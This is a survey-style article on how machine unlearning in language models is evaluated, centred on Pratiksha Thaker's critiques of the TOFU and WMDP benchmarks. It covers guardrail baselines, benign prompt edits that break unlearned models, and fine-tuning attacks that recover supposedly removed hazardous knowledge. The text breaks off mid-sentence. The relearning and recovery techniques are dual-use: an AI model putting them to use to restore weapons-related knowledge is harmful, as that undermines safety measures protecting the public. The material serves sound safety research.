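# Pratiksha Thaker's critiques in the debate over how to evaluate unlearning in language models

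## Unlearning in language models and the benchmarks in dispute

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen training data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the target may be a private person's biography, the text of a series of novels, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers have proposed many methods and mostly compare them on a few public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. They disagree about whether a good score means that a method works, and Pratiksha Thaker has questioned this in three papers.

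Thaker, a computer scientist who works largely on privacy in machine learning, wrote two papers on unlearning with colleagues in 2024 while at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, March 2024) compares resource-intensive unlearning methods with guardrails, which are prompts and filters that block answers without changing the model's weights. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, October 2024) argues that harmless changes to the test questions can undo an apparent success. The group presented its own benchmark in June 2025 in *BLUR: A Benchmark for LLM Unlearning Robust to Forget-Retain Overlap*; the bibliography dblp lists Shengyuan Hu as first author and Thaker as third.

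### What unlearning is for, and how to tell whether it worked

The oldest motive for unlearning is legal. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the deletion of data about them, and a company that has already trained a model on the data cannot comply just by deleting a file. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, add copyright disputes, biased or toxic outputs, and backdoors planted by attackers as further motives. Hazardous knowledge is a somewhat different case, because nobody has asked for a deletion and the developer wants to make the model less useful to an attacker.

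For deletion requests, the obvious standard of success is a new model trained only on the retain set, which is the training data without the part to be removed (the forget set). Anything this retrained model can still answer about the forget set's subject must come from something other than the forget set. An unlearned model should resemble the retrained model as closely as possible. Formal definitions use two small numbers, ε and δ, to bound how far the outcome of unlearning may differ from the outcome of retraining.

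Some early methods were designed around this standard. One of them, SISA (2021), splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the models trained on the deleted data. Lizzo and Heck consider such schemes rarely practical for modern language models because they need a special training pipeline from the start and a lot of storage. Most work on language models therefore aims at approximate unlearning, usually fine-tuning that is meant to imitate the retrained model but isn't guaranteed to do so.

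Outsiders often can't compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the unwanted data, because they have no access to the training data and retraining a large model would cost too much anyway. Evaluations usually rely on two lists of questions instead. Forget queries test whether the unwanted knowledge is gone, and retain queries test whether the rest has survived. For their position paper, Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public repository and found that 82% used this design. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for the evaluations in 31% of the papers. A retrained model would provide a standard for everything the unlearned model might do, but the questions test only a small part of it.

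An early example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on text in which generic words replaced the books' distinctive ones. They asked it 300 questions about the series, had GPT-4 score its familiarity with the books from 0 to 5, and ran standard tests of its general ability.

### TOFU: forgetting people who never existed

It is hard to say what a model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter would be like, since the books turn up all over the web. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, make this point about presidents and pop stars too, and argue that deletion requests will in practice come from people who appear in the training data only a few times. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, imitates that situation with invented people. (They also worked at Carnegie Mellon, so part of this dispute is between colleagues.)

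GPT-4 first wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. In a first trial, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so the researchers fixed birthplaces, genres, parents' jobs and other attributes in advance. They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, after which the models could answer most of the questions. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, or 2, 10 or 20 authors. An unlearning method must remove those authors from the fine-tuned model, using computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the forget set. Separately, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining authors alone. This copy is the retrained model, which they call the "retain model".

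Scoring has two sides. Model utility combines nine numbers: three measures of answer quality, each taken on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world. The combination is a harmonic mean, so one very bad number pulls the whole score down. Forget quality is the more original part, and it rests on a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question, one takes the average probability that the model assigns to several wrong answers and divides it by the probability that it assigns to the right one, with a correction for length:

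$$R = \frac{p(w_1)+p(w_2)+p(w_3)+p(w_4)+p(w_5)}{5\,p(c)}, \qquad p(a) = P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

Here *q* is the question, *c* is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>5</sub> are five false answers in the same form ("romance" where the truth is "historical fiction"). *P* is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and *p* is the same probability corrected for length. The bars around an answer stand for its length in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the correct answer gets a length-corrected probability of 0.6 and the false ones average 0.15, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still favours the correct answer, even if it no longer produces it. A ratio near 1 means that the model favours neither the correct answer nor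 the false ones.

The target is not a ratio of 1, however. Even the retrained model will lean one way or the other on some questions, perhaps because a name suggests a country. So Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves,

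$$D = \sup_x \left| F_U(x) - F_R(x) \right|,$$

where *F<sub>U</sub>* belongs to the unlearned model and *F<sub>R</sub>* to the retrained one. The test turns *D* into a p-value, and this p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means, by the usual convention, that the two models are distinguishable. As a check, the researchers compared models that had never seen the forgotten authors with one another and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. A retrained model against one that had learned everything gave about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

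That is a sensible check, but a p-value is an odd grade. A high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and the test can detect smaller differences when there are more questions. By the paper's formula, the two curves must be about 0.30 apart for the test to reject at the 5% level in the 1% setting, which has 40 forget questions, while a gap of about 0.10 is enough in the 10% setting, which has 400. A high score on the smallest forget set is therefore much weaker evidence than the same score on the largest.

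The first results were poor. The researchers tried four simple methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the correct answers in the forget set become less likely. The other three add data from the retain set, and one of them trains the model to reply that it does not know. With 1% to forget, no Llama model reached a forget quality above 0.01. With more to forget, some runs scored well, but the models were useless and often wrote gibberish. Five months later, in June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 in the 1% setting. Its method trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts the assistant's raw output scores from those of the original model. In the 5% and 10% settings, too, its answers were closest in wording to the retrained model's. So this was probably real progress of some kind, though the 0.99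 comes from the setting with only 40 questions.

The best argument for TOFU is that it has a true reference, a model that never saw the forget set. The authors it describes are invented, so the fine-tuning data are the only possible source of knowledge about them, and the data set is small enough that anyone can train the reference model. No test on real people in a commercial model can offer this. However, TOFU tests the removal of facts that a model learned during brief, late fine-tuning, whereas real requests will mostly concern facts from the main training run. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation "by design". They also concede that TOFU supplies the exact forget and retain sets, which in practice would be hard to find, and that it tests forgetting everything about a person but not forgetting a single fact.

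They also acknowledge a flaw in the forget score. A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities, and its truth ratios can then match those of the retrained model. They rely on model utility to catch such cases, which is a fair defence as long as people read the two scores together.

### WMDP: a danger measured by proxy

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave outside researchers a way to test models for knowledge related to making weapons. Governments and AI companies already ran tests for weapons knowledge but kept them private. The dangerous questions could not be published, so the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about neighbouring knowledge: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Specialists removed whatever they judged sensitive, and two further experts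 checked each biology and chemistry question. The retain test is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. It is used with particular attention to the subjects closest to the forgotten ones.

This benchmark has no retrained model for comparison. An unlearning method receives research papers or code-related documents as its forget set, but not the questions, and should lower the model's accuracy towards 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. It is unknown whether a model trained without the hazardous literature would score 25%. It might score higher by reasoning from ordinary biology.

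The same paper introduced a method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which works on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. Its objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget part pushes the activations on hazardous text at one chosen layer towards a large random vector. The retain part penalises changes from the original model's activations on harmless text (here, Wikipedia articles), and α sets the balance between the two. An earlier version, called CUT, steered the model towards the activations of a "novice" in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction did not matter and that the effect came from making the activations larger. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of a certain kind of text rather than making the model a novice in the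 subject.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

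RMU did far better than the three older methods in the comparison. SCRUB, the strongest of them on biology, only lowered the score there to 43.8 and lost seven points on MMLU. RMU lost just one point on MMLU as a whole, but its score on the ordinary virology exam within MMLU fell close to chance. Li and colleagues say that the method removes too much. This may be partly because they used Wikipedia as retain data. They had collected biology and computing texts for the purpose, but RMU performed worse when the retain data resembled the forget data, apparently because the model then relearned what it was supposed to lose.

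The best evidence on whether the proxy is good comes from 122 biology questions that the team had removed as too sensitive. Zephyr's accuracy on this private set was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. The benchmark therefore seems to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it, at least for multiple-choice answers. But the private questions came from the same process as the public ones, and they provide little evidence of what a person could accomplish with the model's help.

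Li and colleagues raise this limit themselves. Multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks, and a model may have memorised answers from open-access papers. The questions also stay fixed while threats change. They warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

They unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is built, and then fine-tuned it on the forget set; its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They do not count this as a failure because, in their threat model (the statement of who might attack and with what access), a company keeps the weights and serves the model over the internet. Such a company can always unlearn as the last step before serving the model. If anyone can download the weights, the defence does not hold, and they write that attackers could "trivially"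 restore the knowledge.

The people who built these benchmarks made only modest claims for them, but their caveats have not stopped researchers from using the benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still presented a new method as an improvement on RMU because it scored lower on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU, with Zephyr-7B as one of the two test models.

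## Thaker's case that benchmark scores mislead

Thaker's criticism began with *Guardrail Baselines*, in which Thaker and colleagues tested simple prompts and filters on benchmarks that other researchers were using to compare fine-tuning methods. If a one-line filter scores as well as a compute-intensive change to the weights, either the change achieved little or the benchmark cannot measure what it achieved.

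The comparison assumes a threat model in which users reach the model only through an API, which returns answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Users may ask directly about the deleted information, but they don't optimise their inputs to break the defence. Thaker and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a company cannot recall copies of weights it has released, so removing someone's data from a later version does little for that person. Deletion therefore matters most, they argue, when the weights have stayed private. In that case users see only outputs, which a filter can control as well as fine-tuning can.

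### A search for names

On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a prompt telling the model to forget some of them had no effect, but a filter that searched for their names worked almost perfectly. The filter returns a refusal if it finds the name of any author in the forget set. The March 2024 version searched only the model's answers. It caught between 92% and 100% of the forget questions, depending on the size of the forget set, and never blocked a correct answer about the remaining authors. In their October 2024 position paper, Thaker and colleagues searched the questions as well, and in the largest setting the filter missed only one item, which contained just an author's surname. The filter works because nearly every TOFU item concerns exactly one author and gives the full name somewhere.

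These percentages count refusals on forget questions and correct answers on retain questions, whereas TOFU's own forget quality score compares truth ratios with those of the retrained model. Most of the paraphrased answers in the truth ratio's denominator contain the author's name, so the filter makes their probability zero and leaves the ratio undefined. Thaker and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the metric, and add that an API user would never have the retrained model for comparison. One could reply that TOFU is right not to reward the filter, since a retrained model would invent an answer instead of refusing. Either way, a string search can separate TOFU's forget questions from its retain questions, so a method can do well just by learning to tell them apart.

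Prompts did better on the Harry Potter questions. An instruction to answer without any knowledge of the books halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction worked better on larger models and best on GPT-4. But with the prompt in place, Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 0.58 to 0.19. Fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.56.

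WMDP answers are single letters, so an output filter can't tell from them whether a question is hazardous. Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. A preliminary check let through questions outside biology and computer science, and Llama-2-7B judged whether each of the rest would suit an ordinary college exam in those subjects. If it would not, the system told the main model to give a random wrong answer. With the filter, accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, was 56.6%, close to RMU's 57.1% and the original model's 58.1%. Accuracy on virology questions was 48.2% with the filter but about chance with RMU.

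On WMDP's biology questions, though, accuracy was 47.5% with the filter and 31.2% with RMU. Guessing would give 25%, so RMU removed about 84% of the model's advantage over guessing and the filter about 42%. The abstract describes the guardrail results as "comparable to finetuning". That is fair for the retained abilities and for some of the older methods, but it is not true of RMU on the task Li and colleagues designed it for.

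### Ordinary questions that break unlearned models

The position paper, which appeared at the IEEE's SaTML conference in 2025, makes a broader argument. It surveys 72 papers and finds that those using one of the five most common benchmarks had about 80% of the citations. Thaker and colleagues took all 72 from one online list, which they concede may be biased. The list's maintainer, Chris Liu, is the lead author of ECO, one of the methods they criticise. Still, the finding that a few benchmarks dominate seems about right. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey that runs to the middle of 2026, still names TOFU and WMDP among the four benchmarks central to evaluation.

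In their experiments, Thaker and colleagues used the weakest threat model they considered reasonable. A benign user asks coherent English questions about the benchmark's own subject, without optimising inputs or inspecting the weights. Failures in this setting are hard to excuse because ordinary questions are enough to cause them.

One of their prompts joins two TOFU questions, asking who was born in Astana on a certain day in 1952 and who was born in Accra on a certain day in 1953. The answers are Nikolai Abilov, who is in the forget set, and Adwoa Ampomah, who is not. The retrained model, which was not trained on Abilov, makes up something vague about historical fiction and then names Ampomah correctly. Preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer refusals to the true answers, refuses the whole prompt and so withholds Ampomah's name too. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise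 forbidden subjects, lets both names through, including Abilov's, which it should hide.

Thaker and colleagues then scored many such pairs by the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer about the retained author. Preference optimization and ECO did well on retain questions alone but much worse when a forget question was added, mostly because the models refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent's scores were stable but lower to begin with. The retrained model's reply is a useful control because it shows that a model of this size can handle two questions at once. However, they report its reply only for the example, and the overall scores cover only the three unlearning methods.

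In a test on MMLU, Thaker and coauthors replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. They dropped questions containing "except" or "not", where the term might have become a correct answer. The edit should make a question slightly easier, because the new option is usually absurd, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally improve. The model unlearned with RMU lost about 28 points across all subjects and nearly 30 in college biology. A variant with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training to make it more robust, scored below chance in every category.

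The same edit helped the original Zephyr-7B but severely degraded the unlearned version. This is fairly good evidence that the fragility comes from the unlearning, and not just from language models' general sensitivity to small changes of wording.

### The word "college"

Separate lists of forget and retain questions also reward methods that learn to recognise the test. The clearest case is ECO, which Liu, Wang and colleagues presented in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) as a way to unlearn without changing the model's weights. A small classifier estimates the probability that a prompt concerns the forgotten subject. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, before the main model processes them.

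A single number, σ, sets the strength of the corruption. Liu and colleagues tune it by scoring the model's answers with slightly more and slightly less corruption, then moving σ in the direction that brings the scores closer to the retrained model's estimated score. For multiple-choice questions, the estimate can be the score from guessing. The main model needs no training, so they could apply ECO to 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters. They report "nearly zero side effects", but that depends on the classifier.

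Thaker and colleagues found that the WMDP classifier relied on the test questions and did not use the forget data that the benchmark supplies. It also relied on a stock line that the testing software puts before every question to introduce the topic. MMLU topics often have names like "college biology", while WMDP topics never contain the word "college", and the classifier used this difference to separate the two perfectly. Without the stock line, its accuracy was 37%, which is worse than chance.

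They limit this criticism to ECO's first version, of June 2024. In the revised version of October 2024, Liu and colleagues train the WMDP classifier on synthetic questions and use the real ones only for evaluation. They also add a small Llama model as an alternative to their RoBERTa classifier. Because the revised method no longer trains directly on the test set, the 37% applies only to the original method. Synthetic questions could still resemble the test in format, and deleting the stock line again and measuring the effect would be the obvious check.

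Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on WMDP's forget documents, and it did no better than chance on the benchmark's questions, probably because scraped research articles look nothing like multiple-choice items. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With this filter, accuracy on the biology questions fell to 31.7%, level with RMU, while accuracy on virology stayed at 49.4%. The filter matched RMU in biology only after training on questions like those in the test, which shows why it is tempting to train on such questions.

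### How general the failures are

The group built BLUR (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) to test more methods on more data. They wrote overlapping questions for TOFU, WMDP, the Harry Potter task and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. They tested five methods. Three were gradient ascent, SCRUB and negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. The other two were gradient ascent and NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data. The multiple-choice test also included RMU.

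For the combined queries, they joined a forget question to an unrelated retain question and measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survived:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\left|\mathrm{LCS}(a_{\text{original}},\, a_{\text{unlearned}})\right|}{\left|a_{\text{original}}\right|}$$

LCS is the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order. On WMDP, RWKU and the Harry Potter task, recall fell by a factor of two to six for each of the five methods when a forget question accompanied the retain question. Gradient ascent's recall on WMDP, for example, fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

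These factors are probably too large, because the original model's recall on the combined queries would not have been perfect either, and Hu and colleagues don't report it. In one of their examples, the original model's statement of Euler's theorem changes when a question about norovirus comes first. They do compare perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under the original model. On WMDP, combining the queries raised it from 1.4 to 2.1 for the original model and from 108 to 574 for gradient ascent, whose output was already close to gibberish on harmless questions alone. So unlearning does make the problem worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

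Hu and colleagues admit that the combined queries are also artificial, since each is two questions stuck together. They give a better example of the real difficulty, the question of whether Botox (botulinum toxin) is an appropriate treatment for migraines. It concerns both ordinary medicine and a potential weapon, and no one has said what an unlearned model should answer.

Results were more mixed when Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong MMLU option with a term picked at random from a list of terms frequent in the forget data. RMU's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.50, but accuracy for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than one percentage point each. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods make the inserted terms improbable as outputs, which would help the model avoid the wrong option.

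BLUR also supplies three kinds of harmless text for further fine-tuning: text loosely related to the forget set but without the answers, general text such as college biology, and Lorem Ipsum. On WMDP, the overlap between the gradient-ascent model's answers to forget questions and the original model's rose from 0.12 to 0.31 after fine-tuning on the loosely related text, 0.17 after the general text, and 0.15 after Lorem Ipsum.

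All the models in BLUR, and most of the others in this debate, have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Guardrail Baselines*, prompts worked better on larger models, so size may well matter for the other methods too, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Why one word can disrupt a model

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for RMU's weakness. They compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. RMU's training links the words of hazardous texts to a large random vector, and the link holds wherever those words occur. A virus's name in an algebra question can therefore disrupt the model in the same way as a question about the virus.

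In their mathematical account, the term adds small random noise of variance η to the activations at one layer, and the change Δ in the model's output is then random as well:

$$\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta J^{\top} J)$$

*J*, the Jacobian, measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in those activations. A longer random vector in RMU's objective should increase η and make the model more fragile. Dang and colleagues varied the vector's length while keeping the layer fixed, and accuracy on the altered MMLU questions did tend to fall as the length increased.

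Their repair, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little noise of variance ν to the activations that the model should reproduce on harmless text, so that it learns to tolerate small disturbances. Under their assumptions, the probability that the inserted term no longer increases the model's error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[(1 + r)\sqrt{\nu/\eta}\,\right]$$

where *r* is the size of the error's gradient with the term, divided by its size without the term. More noise raises this probability, but never above one half, so the theoretical guarantee is weak. In practice the repair recovered 34% of RMU's lost accuracy, and 66% on average across RMU and two variants, while scores on WMDP and ordinary MMLU stayed about the same.

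The two groups disagree about which methods are fragile. When Dang and colleagues inserted the term "SARS-CoV-2", accuracy was on average 23.3% below the original model's for RMU and its variants, and 43.3% below it for NPO and other preference-based methods. Hu and colleagues had found NPO almost unaffected. Both groups unlearned WMDP data from Zephyr-7B, but they inserted different terms and may have trained at different strengths, which could explain the disagreement.

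Dang and colleagues and BLUR agree better about RMU. Dang and colleagues put its loss at 19%, or 11 or 12 points, and the loss in BLUR is 11 points. Both are less than half of the 28 points in the position paper, although the inserted term was the same. The effect on RMU seems real, but it is probably usually closer to 10 points than to 30.

### Harmless questions after hazardous ones

An odd answer option isn't necessary to produce such failures. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, placed a WMDP question in front of an MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. Their results for Zephyr-7B, in percent, are these:

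| Model | WMDP, biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.6 | 57.5 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

The three unlearned models score similarly on the two standard tests. But when a question comes after a WMDP question, both versions of RMU score near chance, while the original model answers about as well as before. RMU moves the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, whereas RA², the method Ling and colleagues propose, moves them towards nearby activations from harmless text. RA² does better than RMU but still scores about 14 points below the original model. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the gap between the methods is smaller, with RA² scoring 50.6% and RMU 44.5%, against 73.0% for the original.

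One of their experiments isolates the cause particularly well by reversing the direction of the push, so that it drove the activations away from those of harmless text. Accuracy stayed at about 29% on WMDP biology and about 57% on MMLU, but accuracy on MMLU questions asked after a WMDP question dropped from 43.0% to 24.0%. The two models would therefore look equal on the usual pair of scores, although one of them does no better than guessing when a harmless question follows a hazardous one. This is probably the best support for Thaker's argument from outside her group.

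### Asking again

Many evaluations score one answer per question, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at every step. Deployed chatbots usually pick among the likely tokens at random, and a user who repeats a question may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the most revealing of *k* answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

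*S<sub>j</sub>* is a score between 0 and 1 for how far the *j*-th answer gives away the forgotten fact. In the paper, which Reisizadeh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they conclude that "almost all" existing methods fail to forget. On TOFU, with a model of one billion parameters and the most random sampling that they tried, they obtained these values:

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
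|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The rise from left to right is less alarming than it looks, because even the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, gives the right fact in at least one of 128 answers for about 62% of the questions. Many of the facts must be guessable, and a guess with a 1% chance of being right will succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 72% of the time. Only the excess over the retrained model is evidence of leakage. For NPO, that excess is about 4 points with one answer and 12 points with 128, so the leak is real but much smaller than the raw figure of 0.745 suggests.

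LoUK and BLUR-NPO (which is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark despite its name) end slightly below the retrained model, so this measure gives no sign that they leak. RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples the model's answers during training and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. It ends close to zero, which suits a developer who wants the right answer never to appear, even by luck, but is far below the retrained model, which never knew the facts.

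## Whether recovered knowledge was only hidden

Thaker's tests change only the questions, not the model, so they can show that an unlearned model behaves badly but not whether the forgotten knowledge is still in its weights. Four of her coauthors studied that question without her in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They further fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text that did not contain the forgotten answers, and the models produced many of those answers again. They concluded that existing methods "simply suppress the model outputs".

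This kind of relearning requires more access to the model than Thaker assumed. The attacker must be able to fine-tune it, either because its weights are public or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Hu and colleagues concede that a filter in front of the model, like the ones Thaker tested, would be a simple defence. The filter would help only while the company controls it.

### From recovery to suppression

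Researchers cannot yet read individual facts off the weights of a large model, so they have to infer what it knows from its behaviour. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) therefore studies the question in a two-layer network, where researchers can inspect the stored knowledge directly.

If an unlearned model can't answer a question but can after fine-tuning on new text, the answer came from that text, from a guess, or from something the model had already stored. If the text neither contains nor implies the answer, and the answer is too specific to guess, it must have been in the weights all along. A convincing experiment therefore needs answers that nobody could guess, and a check that a model never trained on those answers still can't give them after fine-tuning on the same text.

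The Harry Potter experiment meets both conditions fairly well. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on eight paragraphs of one of the novels until it had largely memorised them, then unlearned the same paragraphs with gradient ascent, NPO and other methods. The new text was a GPT-written description of Harry, Ron and Hermione, which gave their birthdays, wands and personalities but nothing from the eight paragraphs. They tested the model on 15 passages of 80 words, giving it the first half of each and comparing its continuation with the book's using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

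After unlearning reduced the overlap, fine-tuning on the description raised it again, most clearly for gradient ascent and NPO. In one case the model finished a sentence from the novel word for word, and in another it mixed in phrases from elsewhere in the excerpt. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama 2, which had not memorised the paragraphs, on the same description. Its overlap was 0.145 before and 0.141 after, so the description alone did not teach it the book's wording.

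A second Harry Potter test fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of the novels, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The answer to every test question was Hermione Granger. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Emily" when asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. It answered correctly after 400 steps of fine-tuning, but answered "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. The success rate exceeded 70% when the unlearning had been light and fell as the unlearning went further. An untouched Llama 2 could not serve as a control because its web training data would have mentioned Hermione many times.

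Using TOFU's invented authors avoids that problem. Hu and colleagues unlearned ten of them from Phi-1.5, fine-tuned the model on data that named only one book by each, and asked it for the other titles. The model succeeded in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and in at most 40% after 30 steps of unlearning. A plain Phi-1.5 given the same data never succeeded. A title such as "Le Petit Sultan" is hard to guess, so these results are good evidence that some of the titles had survived unlearning.

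They explain the effect with an artificial example. Unlearning usually makes each word of a text less likely, given the words before it, but doesn't necessarily break the association between one word and the next. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". This also made "Mark" more likely. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps. The rate was 23% when the pair had occurred three times and zero when it had occurred once.

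On WMDP, GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B's average was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, close to its level before unlearning. With RMU, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 52% to 31% after unlearning and returned to 48% after relearning, but the average grade for written answers fell from 5.92 to 1.89 and then rose only to 2.24. These experiments have no control like the one for the novel, because no version of Zephyr lacks the knowledge being tested. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) also found that supposedly unlearned knowledge was recoverable.

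### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a definition. Suppose that a model has learned the answer *Y* to some question, that θ stands for its weights, and that *U* is an unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The definition only makes sense for answers that one can't work out from general knowledge, which is why the example concerns the exact year and not the century.

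To estimate this, they collect facts that reveal nothing about one another and split them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on *T* and test it on *V*. Retraining should restore the model's answers on *V* if the method only taught it not to answer, but not if the method removed the facts, because the facts in *T* can't supply those in *V*. The design therefore allows much more fine-tuning than a test that uses facts related to the answers. But it requires that a model that knew neither group would gain nothing on *V* from training on *T*.

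Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B using the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For each method they tried, including RMU, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If guessing gives 25% accuracy, a model that scored 60% before unlearning and 53% after retraining has recovered 88% of its accuracy but only 80% of its advantage over guessing.

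Unlike with the other data sets, retraining recovered nothing from a fourth, made up of random names and birthdays. This result comes from a corrected version, because the first contained duplicate names with conflicting birthdays, an error found thanks to a reviewer. Roger reports the correction alongside his account of the work, *The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM Weights* (2024). The result shows that a method can pass the test, but it also worried the researchers, since they had added the birthdays by fine-tuning, just as TOFU adds its authors. They suspect that such facts are easier to remove than facts from the main training run, and that TOFU may therefore make unlearning look too reliable. Their evidence is a single data set, and Hu's success with the book titles shows that facts added by fine-tuning don't always disappear.

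One reader of Roger's post objected that perfect removal of Harry Potter might leave a "giant HP-shaped hole" that a little related text would quickly fill. By Deeb and Roger's definition, though, a model still contains the information if what remains determines what is missing. This problem hardly arises with independent facts, because knowing one event's date doesn't help to work out another's.

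Researchers still use the split. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts 80% of the facts in *T* and 20% in *V*. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% before unlearning. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and the paper's best method, which combines several techniques, lowered it to 25.9%. Retraining raised the score to 54.6% after RMU, but only to 31.6% after the combined method.

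Their explanation concerns the directions in which a model's activations vary. Most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* is about

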